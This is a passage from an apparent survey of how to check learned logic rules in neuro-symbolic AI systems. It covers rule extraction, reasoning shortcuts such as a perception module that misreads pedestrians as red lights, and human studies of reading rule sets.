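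If the rule passes in all of these cases, it is sound for every dataset, provided that adding facts can never lower the network's scores. Morris and colleagues meet this condition by allowing no negative weights and using a suitable formula for the final score. For some of these networks, they can also produce a full set of rules equivalent to the network. Popular formulas based on distance don't meet the condition, because they subtract one entity's numbers from another's.

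For any model, a failed test proves that the rule is unsound. In the flu example, the smallest dataset for the plain chain rule has Alice in contact with one flu patient. The model's score is 1 and it makes no diagnosis, so the rule is unsound.

Networks that average over their neighbours are harder to describe. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that such a network can predict a property exactly when at least half of a thing's neighbours have it. No set of rules in first-order logic, which includes "not", "for some" and "for every", can express "at least half". They searched for simple sound rules in trained networks, with these averages over five runs:

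| Dataset | Accuracy | Sound rules found |
|---|---|---|
| LUBM (a university) | 91.5% | 11.6 |
| FB237v1 | 71.8% | 136 |
| NELLv1 | 93.4% | 1 |
| WN18RRv1 | 95.5% | 0 |
| WN-sym | 100% | 0.4 |

The search covered only short rules on the first three datasets, but it was exhaustive for this type of rule on the last two. So a network can be 95.5% accurate without matching any simple rule, and high accuracy does not indicate that there are rules to extract. WN-sym is the more surprising case because simple rules generated part of its data.

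Some of the rules that Morris and Horrocks found are absurd. On LUBM, one was that everything is a publication. The rule is sound, meaning that the network does predict this for every person, course and department. They attribute this to publications having no incoming links in the dataset. A reader could not detect the fault from the overall accuracy of 91.5%, but can see it directly in the rule. They can always construct a sound rule for an individual prediction, but on LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average. When they looked for a simple rule first, they found one for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

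### Making the printed rules the model

Printed rules match the trained model if the model uses those same rules to make predictions. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a system, FLARE, that is trained this way. Whenever FLARE makes a prediction, even during training, each condition uses exactly one variable and one range of values. FLARE uses a softer version with mixed conditions only to calculate weight updates. On 42 datasets, FLARE scored 7.7 to 12.4 points higher than the other rule learners in the comparison and about as high as random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

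FLARE's rules are easy to misread without their weights. Each rule adds or subtracts points for a class in proportion to how far its conditions hold, and the model predicts the class with the most points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested. Much of what such a model has learned is therefore in the weights. In their example, a prediction about one person's income depends on seven main rules, and 28 more apply to a degree of 0.10 or less. FLARE works on tabular data, so these results don't show how well the approach would work with relations and invented predicates.

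In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) removes the difference between the rules and the network by training the network until it becomes a formula. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. With the right weights and bias, it computes exactly Łukasiewicz's "and" or his "or", which is x + y capped at 1. If every weight settles at −1, 0 or 1 and the biases fit, the formula describes the network exactly. One of the paper's three training methods produced whole-number weights in every run on six datasets. Some neurons may still have a combination of weights and bias that matches no formula, in which case the printed rules contain the closest approximation.

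An exact formula can still be wrong about the task. On MONK-3, a benchmark about classifying robots, Leandro's network gave a formula that is 97.2% accurate and presumably means "neither octagonal nor wearing a blue jacket". By the benchmark's definition, an octagonal robot also belongs to the class if it wears a green jacket and holds a sword. Such robots make up 12 of the 432 possible ones, or 2.8%, which matches the formula's error rate.

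Rules that almost match the trained model may not be accurate enough for a system that runs for a long time. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts controllers with a fixed number of states from trained networks. It proves that a controller and its network behave identically as long as the weight on options other than the chosen one stays within certain bounds. In the paper's measurements, nearly all the weight was on one option at each step, but the paper notes that such measurements can't establish equivalence for runs of unlimited length.

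With ∂ILP, a person can get a similar effect after training by setting the weight of each printed rule to 1 and all the others to 0, then running that program in place of the trained model. Every trace is then exact. GLIDR's results suggest that performance may drop, so the new program needs the same tests as any other edit. It would be an improvement at the junction, though, because only the five hidden rules supported going at the red light, and without them the valuation of go is 0.

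## When a symbol in a rule does not mean what its name says

A printout that matches the trained model exactly can still mislead a reader if its predicates don't mean what their names suggest. Evans and Grefenstette encountered this problem in one series of image experiments with ∂ILP. They removed the last step of their trained digit classifier, so ∂ILP had to learn which number each kind of image stood for, guided only by whether the final answer was right.

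One task was the predecessor relation, such as whether the second number comes just before the first. The model learned to read every image of n as 9 − n, so a picture of a 4 became 5 and a picture of a 3 became 6. It then used the successor relation. In simplified form, the rule was:

```
target() ← image1(X), image2(Y), succ(X,Y)
```

For pictures of a 4 and a 3, the rule checks succ(5,6), which is true, and 3 does come just before 4. The rule gives the right answers, but a reader would think it describes the opposite relation. If someone changed it to succ(Y,X) to fix the apparent mistake, it would reject every pair it should accept, and accept pairs such as 3 and 4.

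Other tasks had similar results. When the model had to tell whether two numbers were the same, it sometimes read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1, which doesn't affect the answer. When it had to recognise zero, it read zeros reliably but spread its guesses for any other digit over many numbers, because the task never required it to tell them apart. Evans and Grefenstette found this an intriguing illustration of how arbitrary symbols are. Someone tracing a fault therefore can't treat an atom's name as evidence of what it detects.

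### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a system's outputs are correct and obey its rules but its symbols are attached to the wrong things in the input. This can happen because training usually checks only the final output. If the rules lead from several sets of symbols to the same output, and the network is flexible enough to learn any of them, nothing favours the right set.

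Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example with the digits 0 to 3. The training data contain only two sums: a picture of a 0 and a picture of a 3 make 3, and a picture of a 1 and a picture of a 2 make 3. Even if the system has to use each number exactly once, eight assignments fit:

| Picture of 0 | Picture of 1 | Picture of 2 | Picture of 3 |
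|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first row is correct. More pictures of the same two sums wouldn't help, because every row gets them all right.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of symbol combinations that lead to the same output. If there are M such combinations, there are M^M ways to map them onto one another without changing the output. Marconato and colleagues give the example of two bits, where the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two combinations lead to each output, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 assignments, of which 15 are wrong. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only wrong assignment left is the one that swaps 0 and 1 in both bits. Reading objects one at a time is therefore a simple precaution, though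 it doesn't always remove every shortcut.

Their main example is a self-driving car with two correct rules:

```
stop ← red(X)
stop ← pedestrian(X)
```

Suppose the perception module reports a red light whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops for both. Even if the training data contained every combination of lights and pedestrians, all correctly labeled, this fault would never cause a wrong action.

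Marconato and colleagues point out that such a system is usable if only its outputs need to be correct. Problems arise when someone relies on the symbols, for example to explain an action or add a new rule. A formal proof that the car always stops when pedestrian(X) is true would be valid here but worthless, because pedestrian(X) is never true.

### How a sensible repair can put pedestrians at risk

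Marconato and colleagues also consider what happens if an ambulance uses the same perception module. In an emergency, an ambulance may pass a red light if nobody is on the road. Here is how a repair could go wrong:

1. On an emergency run, the ambulance stops at a red light on an empty road, which it shouldn't do.
2. The trace leads to the rule stop ← red(X), with red(X) at 0.98. There really is a red light, so the reader decides that perception is working and the rule is at fault.
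3. The reader adds an exception: stop ← red(X), not emergency().
4. In a repeat of the test, the ambulance passes the red light, and the repair seems to have worked.
5. On the next emergency run, a pedestrian steps onto the road. The perception module reports a red light and no pedestrian, so neither rule applies and the ambulance has no reason to stop.

| Emergency situation | red(X) | pedestrian(X) | Before the repair | After the repair |
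|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty road | 0.98 | 0.02 | stops needlessly | goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian, no red light | 0.98 | 0.02 | stops, correctly | goes, dangerously |

Both rows have the same atoms, so no rule that uses only these predicates can treat the two situations differently. The fix has to be in the perception module. In the second step, the reader judged that module correct after checking one atom in one scene.

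The trace of the accident would also be misleading, because it would show an ambulance passing a red light in an emergency, as intended. Someone who read the trace without watching the video might blame the new exception and delete it. The ambulance would stop for pedestrians again, but the system would have lost a sound rule and would still have the real fault.

### When the system learns its rules as well

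In the driving example, a person wrote the rules, but a system such as ∂ILP with learned perception can adjust its rules and symbols to fit each other, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error a joint reasoning shortcut.

In one example, a system has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. The system can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answers for the three kinds of training pair (0, 0 and 1), but for a 4 followed by a 7 it gives −1 instead of 1. Both the symbols and the rule are simpler than the true ones, and they fail on every even-odd pair.

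Learning the rules greatly increases the number of shortcuts. For a version of this task with the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns it.

They don't count every misleading name as a shortcut. A system has what they call the intended semantics if it meets two conditions:

- Each learned symbol corresponds to exactly one true concept, though possibly under another name or in another order.
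- The learned rules undo the renaming, so that the system is right on every possible input, including kinds that were absent from training.

The 9 − n model meets both conditions. Every digit has its own symbol, and the successor rule exactly reverses the renaming. The rule is confusing to read, but anyone with ten labelled pictures could work out the code and translate the rule. The model that recognised zero fails the first condition because it didn't keep the other digits apart, so there is no code to work out.

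Bortolotti and colleagues also prove a condition under which shortcuts are impossible. If every definite combination of symbols and rules that fits the training data has the intended semantics, then so does any system that fits the data perfectly. The proof assumes that the input determines the true symbols and that the symbols determine the answer. It also assumes that a system can't become more confident in an answer by dividing its probability between symbols that lead to different answers.

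To see what happens in practice, they tested several systems on three tasks. One was a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns symbols and rules together. Another was DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules and had to learn only the symbols. These are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. To score the learned rules, Bortolotti and colleagues fed them the true symbols:

| Task | Answers | Symbols | Learned rules | DeepProbLog's symbols |
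|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Is the sum of two digits odd? | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Classify a scene of 2 to 4 objects | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The system learned its best symbols and rules on the task where its answers were worst. That task has no shortcuts, because the sums of all the digit pairs together determine every digit. On the other two tasks, its answers were nearly perfect, but its symbols and rules would be useless for diagnosis. DeepProbLog's results are hardly better on the scenes, so correct rules don't guarantee correct symbols.

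They then trained a different network on the odd-sum task with the missing pairs. It first predicts the two digits, then the answer. They tried labelling the digits, training the rule part separately on true digits with their answers, and doing both:

| Extra help in training | Answers on familiar kinds of pair | Answers on even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule part trained on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
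| Digits labelled | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling the digits wasn't enough, because a system that reads every digit correctly can still learn a rule that works only for pairs it has already seen. Even with both kinds of help, the rule part's score on new pairs averaged only 0.69 and varied widely. Someone who has confirmed what the symbols mean therefore still has to check the rules.

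### Checking symbols against labelled inputs

The most direct way to find a shortcut is to compare the system's atoms with a person's labels for the same inputs. The choice of inputs matters because the ambulance's red(X) could look perfect on scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian, or with neither. A few pictures of a pedestrian without a red light would expose the shortcut.

If the possible assignments are known, very few labels may be enough. In the example with eight assignments, finding out how the system reads a picture of a 0 leaves just two of them, and a picture of a 1 then settles the matter. Takemura and colleagues consider the related problem of how many labels a learner needs to find the right assignment. If there are k shortcuts and r symbols, the number is at least:

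```
log(k + 1) / log(r), rounded up
```

With 7 shortcuts and 4 symbols, that is 2 labels. In the worst case, the learner needs a label for every symbol whose meaning is in doubt. These figures assume that the system classifies all pictures of the same digit the same way. Real classifiers also misclassify individual pictures, so a person should check several pictures of each digit.

### Labels, prototypes and extra rules

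Labels can also prevent shortcuts during training, but labelling every symbol in every image is expensive. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) try to use only a few labels. Their method gives each concept a prototype, the average of the network's internal representations of a few labelled examples. The system classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. Each training step then uses both the rules and the image's similarity to the labelled examples.

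They added prototypes to DeepProbLog and three other systems. As a control, they used the same labelled images to train an ordinary perception network in advance, with over 150 altered copies for the first two tasks. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores for concepts:

| Task | Labelled images | No labels | Training in advance | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits, with few combinations | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
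| Patterns of coloured shapes | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Real driving scenes | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the digits, the prototypes themselves made a large difference. On the shapes, nearly all the improvement came from having labels, since the control did almost as well. On the driving task, the score doubled but remained very low, and the increase was no larger than the variation between runs. The system did, however, confuse fewer concepts with one another.

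The method also depends on having an example of each concept. On the shapes, leaving one concept unlabeled lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving two unlabeled lowered it to 0.42.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried three other remedies: making the network reconstruct the image from its symbols, rewarding it for using all the symbols evenly, and labelling every 4 and 9 in the training data, which takes far more labels than the prototypes do. With DeepProbLog on the digit task, none scored above 0.07 by itself, but the last two together reached 0.96. With another system, all three together reached 0.35, compared with 0.98 for prototypes. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, had already concluded from an early systematic analysis that shortcuts are difficult to deal with.

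Another approach is to add training tasks that a system can't solve if it assigns the wrong meanings to symbols. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this with the digits 0 to 4. They began with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A system must read 0 and 1 correctly to satisfy the first two sums. It can satisfy the other two by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

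Their own method writes a fixed logic program as a matrix and ties each output of the network to one atom, so that a broken rule sends a training signal straight to the output responsible. They compared it with DeepProbLog, NeurASP and other systems. These are the shares of digits that each system read correctly:

| Training sums | Assignments that fit | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
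| The original four | 3 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| Also 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| Also 0 + 2 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Also 0 + 2 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| All seven | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

Pictures of 0 and 1 make up about 41% of the test images, so the first row suggests that both the matrix method and NeurASP ended with a wrong assignment in practically every run. The fifth sum leaves only the correct assignment, but the matrix method still made many mistakes with it, so its training often failed to find that assignment. Removing every shortcut from a task therefore doesn't guarantee correct symbols.

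DeepProbLog's score of 0.2% points to failed training or a problem with the set-up rather than a shortcut. Any system that satisfied 0 + 0 = 0 would read the zeros correctly, and zeros make up 19% of the images.

Takemura and Inoue also removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A system can obey this rule by never calling a turned image a 9. One system, Semantic Loss, never called a turned 6 a 9 and recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog 97.7%. On a second collection of handwriting, these figures fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

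NeurASP also ties its outputs to single atoms, but it recognised no 6s. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that this design alone does not prevent shortcuts. They tested their method only on digit tasks, with programs that contain no variables, so it isn't clear how well it would work on street scenes or with rules like those of ∂ILP.

### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

Ideally, a designer would check before training whether the rules and examples allow any shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino proved how hard this is in general, for systems whose rules are fixed:

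- **Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete.** One wrong assignment that fits is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, and checking that it fits is quick. Proving that there is none can mean excluding an enormous number of assignments, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every large task.
- **Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.** This is at least as hard, because a count of zero would also answer the first question.
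- **Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.** A repair here means choosing, from a list of options, which symbols to fix to their correct meaning so that no shortcut is left.

These results concern the worst case. On eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 network outputs, the search took about half a second or less, although it stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts. Some of the results were:

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each symbol has one use | Outputs fixed in the repair |
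|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4, four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of digits, with few combinations | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Real driving scenes | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |

Outside the digit tasks, the search used only a few made-up examples per task. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a full training set might allow fewer shortcuts than the search found. A count of zero shortcuts would still be reliable.

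For the digits, fixing one or two outputs was enough. For the shapes and the driving scenes, the repair had to fix every output, which saves no work compared with labelling an example of each symbol from the start. On a second driving task, also with 21 outputs, the repair failed even after 100 rounds. Each round fixes another output, so 21 rounds should always be enough. The cause may be in the software, since NP-hardness applies only to finding the smallest repair.

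A designer can run the quick search first. If it finds a shortcut, the designer can then label the symbols whose meaning is in doubt, or all the symbols if there are only a few dozen. With ∂ILP, a search before training would have to cover every combination of candidate rules and symbol assignments. After training, the designer could run the search on the finished program to list the meanings its symbols might have, then use labelled images to find out which of them the model learned.

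## Whether people can find the fault by reading the rules

Even if a printout matches the model and its symbols mean what their names suggest, someone still has to work out what the rules do together. That can be hard with a program of four lines. The two "less than" programs that Evans and Grefenstette obtained from pictures of digits show why. Both correctly decide whether the left digit is smaller than the right one. The first is:

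```
target()   ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X)   ← image1(Y), pred2(Y,X)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← pred2(Z,Y), pred2(X,Z)
```

Here image1(Y) means that the left picture shows Y, and image2(X) that the right picture shows X. The last two lines define "less than": X is less than Y if Y comes right after X, or if some Z lies between them. The second program is:

```
target()   ← image2(X), pred1(X)
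pred1(X)   ← succ(Y,X), pred2(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), image1(Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(Y,Z)
```

Suppose the left picture shows a 2 and the right one a 4, and the numbers go up to 5:

1. The third line starts from the left digit. Since 3 comes right after 2, it derives pred2(3,2).
2. The fourth line goes up one number at a time, deriving pred2(4,3) and then pred2(5,4). Evans and Grefenstette call this a "ladder".
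3. The second line collects the numbers on the ladder, which are 3, 4 and 5.
4. The first line checks whether the right digit is one of them. It is, so the program accepts the pair.

A reader could easily think this program has an error, because no line compares the two digits and because pred2 looks like "one more than", yet pred2(1,0) is false when the left picture shows a 2. Someone who thought pred2 wrongly excluded this case might delete image1(Y) from the third line. The program would then accept every pair in which the right digit isn't 0.

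The atom succ(Y,X) can also mislead readers. It is redundant in the second line, because pred2 already links each number only to the one before it, but essential in the fourth, because without it X could be any number.

### How well people apply a correct program

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard under which a machine learning system should be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the examples. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first demonstration of a system meeting this standard, after an experiment on what makes logic programs hard to understand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends this kind of test.

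In that first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read four short programs about family relations. All of them had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each program defined a predicate called p, and the students answered seven questions about it, such as whether p holds for two particular people. They also had to give p a meaningful name:

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score with a wrong name |
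|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The "ancestor" program is short but recursive, with the same form as the bus-route program. Every student also saw it last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores. Students who misnamed it typically chose a name that was too general, such as "related". Someone who read the program that way would wrongly report a fault when it failed to link two cousins.

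Students who named the invented predicate correctly scored higher, but it is unclear whether the name helped them answer or answering helped them find the name. Some invented predicates have no good name, such as the one Jiang and Luo couldn't interpret in the block-stacking agent.

Muggleton and colleagues also tested whether an invented predicate makes a program easier to read. An invented predicate for "parent" shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but they found no general benefit. Scores rose by about 1.6 points in the hardest condition, where father and mother also had meaningless names, and even that difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

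The second experiment used a made-up chemistry problem with the same structure as "grandparent". Of 43 new students, 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before reading the four rules Metagol had learned, and 5.24 afterwards. Students who read the rules without first trying the examples averaged 4.33, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

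The starting score probably exaggerates the gain. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing those would have earned 2.5 points on average. Even with correct rules, students with a good background in logic got between a quarter and two fifths of the answers wrong.

### When an explanation makes people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that learned rules can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so that people couldn't rely on experience. Their system learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The strategy for two moves depends on pairs, which are two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, so the opponent can block only one pair.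 This strategy takes two rules, and the one for three moves takes seven, including those two.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half trained with explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had based on the rules. The others saw only which moves were right. Everyone then chose moves in 15 positions:

- **One move from winning:** the explanations made no clear difference.
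- **Two moves:** people with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028).
- **Three moves:** people did worse after the explanations than before them (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to use than solving the problem directly. Counting pairs meets the second condition because it saves the player from working through the opponent's replies. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could manage about two rules and a group of students about four, so seven would be too many for either.

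Those limits come from the same experiment they are meant to explain, so they need testing on other tasks. The student comparison also had only nine people, seven with explanations and two without. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. Still, the fall in scores is a reason for caution in diagnosis, where a person may have to keep more than seven rules in mind.

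### Language models as translators

A language model can put rules into plain English. In *Rule2Text* (2025), annotators rated such explanations of rules from knowledge graphs as more correct and clearer when the model was also given the type of thing each variable stood for. These ratings don't show whether people can use the explanations to find a fault.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, using a fault-finding task. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one broken gate and had to choose the most informative first test. The best strategy is to pick a test that splits the suspect gates roughly in half, as Shapiro's divide and query does for programs. An ILP system learned this strategy as a logic program with five invented predicates. Language models then translated the program, gave its predicates intuitive names and wrote explanations.

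Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short ones by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two similar tasks, one about blocked water pipes and the other about searching an ordered list.

Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations led to clearly better choices on circuits than the language models' explanations or no explanation. The language models' explanations were no better than none. This comparison was exploratory and had fewer than 20 people per group on average, so it needs repeating. Yet three language models had rated text generated this way above hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies. Two of the three had also written explanations. Ai and colleagues think the generated text was too long and complex for the task.

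The researchers also had to choose the explanations by hand. Some of the highest-rated ones for one task ignored the structure of the circuit, a serious error. Anyone using a translation to find a faulty rule therefore has to consider that the translation itself may be wrong.

### What makes a rule set slow to read

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists common sources of difficulty, including the number of rules, their length, the number of different properties they mention and how much they overlap. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured several of these separately. They wrote rules about what imaginary aliens eat or which medicines they need, so nobody could answer from general knowledge:

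| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| one more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds |
| one more line | about 1 second |
| one more term in each conclusion | about 2 seconds |
| one more repetition of a condition | no reliable effect |

A newly defined concept plays the same role as an invented predicate. Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concept had its own name and line than when it was written out wherever the rules needed it. This is a drawback for ∂ILP, whose limit of two atoms per body forces it to create extra definitions. Substituting those definitions back into the rules, as in the traffic-light trace, should make a printout quicker to read as long as the combined rules stay short.

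None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first, so the difficulty probably slowed them down instead. The researchers kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules.

People also took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed input would change the verdict than to predict an outcome, and they made more mistakes. Someone tracing an error needs to answer questions about changed inputs, such as whether the car would have stopped if the side-road light had not been there.

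Weights make rules more work to read. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people thought aloud while they used explanations of an AI's decisions. Those given rules followed the path from one threshold to the next. Some of those given weights avoided the multiplication and estimated the result from how large the values looked. Reading a ∂ILP printout requires both following rules and combining weights. Estimating could easily mislead a reader of the block-stacking program, where every rule has a weight above 0.9 but the final valuation is only 0.72.

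Readers also can't reliably judge a rule by how plausible it looks. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports a study in which people judged which of two rules was more plausible. They did not find longer rules less plausible, and on two datasets they found them more plausible. An unnecessary condition, such as "grey" in the rule about large cubes, might therefore make a faulty rule more convincing.

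### Rules that overlap or repeat each other

Some problems involve more than one rule, so people can't find them by reading each rule separately. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) defines two of them. Negative overlap means that two rules with different conclusions can apply to the same input. Redundancy means that deleting some rule, or some condition in a rule, would not change which inputs the rules with the same conclusion cover.

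They illustrate both with four rules, rewritten here in the notation used so far:

```
1.  class1 ← salary > 0, size ≠ 140, age > 10, colour = blue, weight > 80
2.  class1 ← salary > 0, size = 140
3.  class1 ← salary > 0, weight > 90
4.  class0 ← size > 120, weight < 85
```

Rules 1 and 4 overlap negatively, because both can apply to someone who weighs 82. According to the background knowledge, only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so the salary condition in rule 1 makes age > 10 redundant. The condition size ≠ 140 is also redundant, though less obviously. Without it, rule 1 would also cover people of size 140, but rule 2 already covers them.

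Rule 3 as a whole is not redundant as printed, though Siala and colleagues say it is. It is the only rule that puts someone with a salary, weight 95, size 150 and the colour red in class 1. It would be redundant if rule 1 didn't mention colour. If a slip like this can get into a four-line example in a paper about redundancy, readers of larger rule sets are likely to make similar ones.

Both problems are common in the output of widely used software:

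| Learner | Average number of rules | Share of conflicting pairs that overlap | Models with conditions made redundant by other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (rule sets) | 175 | 50% | 13 of 127 |
| Boomer (rule sets) | 97 | 99% | 20 of 180 |
| scikit-learn (classification trees) | 35 | none | 175 of 196 |
| Interpretable AI (classification trees) | 17 | none | 135 of 177 |

Here, a conflicting pair is any two rules with different conclusions. A tree's rules don't overlap because each input follows a single path. Boomer's rules overlap by design, since it adds up the votes of many rules to improve accuracy. In the scikit-learn trees that have redundant conditions, an average of 33% of conditions are redundant, so a reader may spend a third of their effort on conditions that do nothing.

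Overlap is the more serious problem for diagnosis. A rule's body is enough to explain its conclusion only if no conflicting rule can apply at the same time. Otherwise, the reader also has to know which rule takes precedence.

Software can find rules that overlap. Siala and colleagues use a logic solver to check whether the bodies of two rules can be true at the same time. For a small grid, one could try every square. Such a check would have flagged the cliff-walking agent's rules for moving right and down, which both apply at the right-hand wall. A similar check finds inputs to which no rule applies, such as the starting position in the block-stacking task. Not every result is a fault, because an agent may have several good moves, but a person can use the list of overlaps and gaps to decide where to look first.

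### Following a rule and finding a fault

The experiments so far mostly measure whether people can use correct rules. Spotting an error is a different skill, and the two can conflict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions, with only some of them able to see how the model worked. Those shown a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing inside the model made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. These models were not logic rules, and the mistakes were in predictions, so the result may not apply to people looking for a faulty rule.

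People can predict an AI's decisions well without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned to predict an AI's decisions from explanations that were correct to different degrees. With fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of them could state the AI's rule. In all, 14 people stated the rule correctly when the explanations were fully correct and 17 when they were 85% correct, but only 4 did at 70% and 2 at 55%. If learned rules work the same way, a printout that misrepresents part of the model could keep a reader from understanding the rest.

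People have found faults by reading learned rules when the task was easier because the rules were short and their predicates had familiar names. Two students picked out false family rules in the DRUM study, and someone corrected NESTA's rule for taking objects.

Evans and Grefenstette reply that even a complex learned program is easier to understand than a large array of numbers. That is almost certainly true, although none of these experiments gave anyone an array of network weights to read. A patient reader can work through the ladder program in a few minutes. But analysts usually diagnose a network with heat maps, probes and groups of failed cases, not by reading its weights. The rules therefore have to be more useful than those methods, and in the island game an explanation based on seven rules was worse than no explanation.

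A direct test would plant a fault in a learned program and compare people who read the rules with people who only watch the agent. Two experiments have used parts of this design, but without logic rules. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems, presented in one of four formats. Some of the solutions had planted errors. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried to identify why an agent in a game had failed, and about half of them were given explanations. A version for learned rules should also include correct but strange programs like the ladder, because otherwise a reader who reported a fault in every program would never be wrong.
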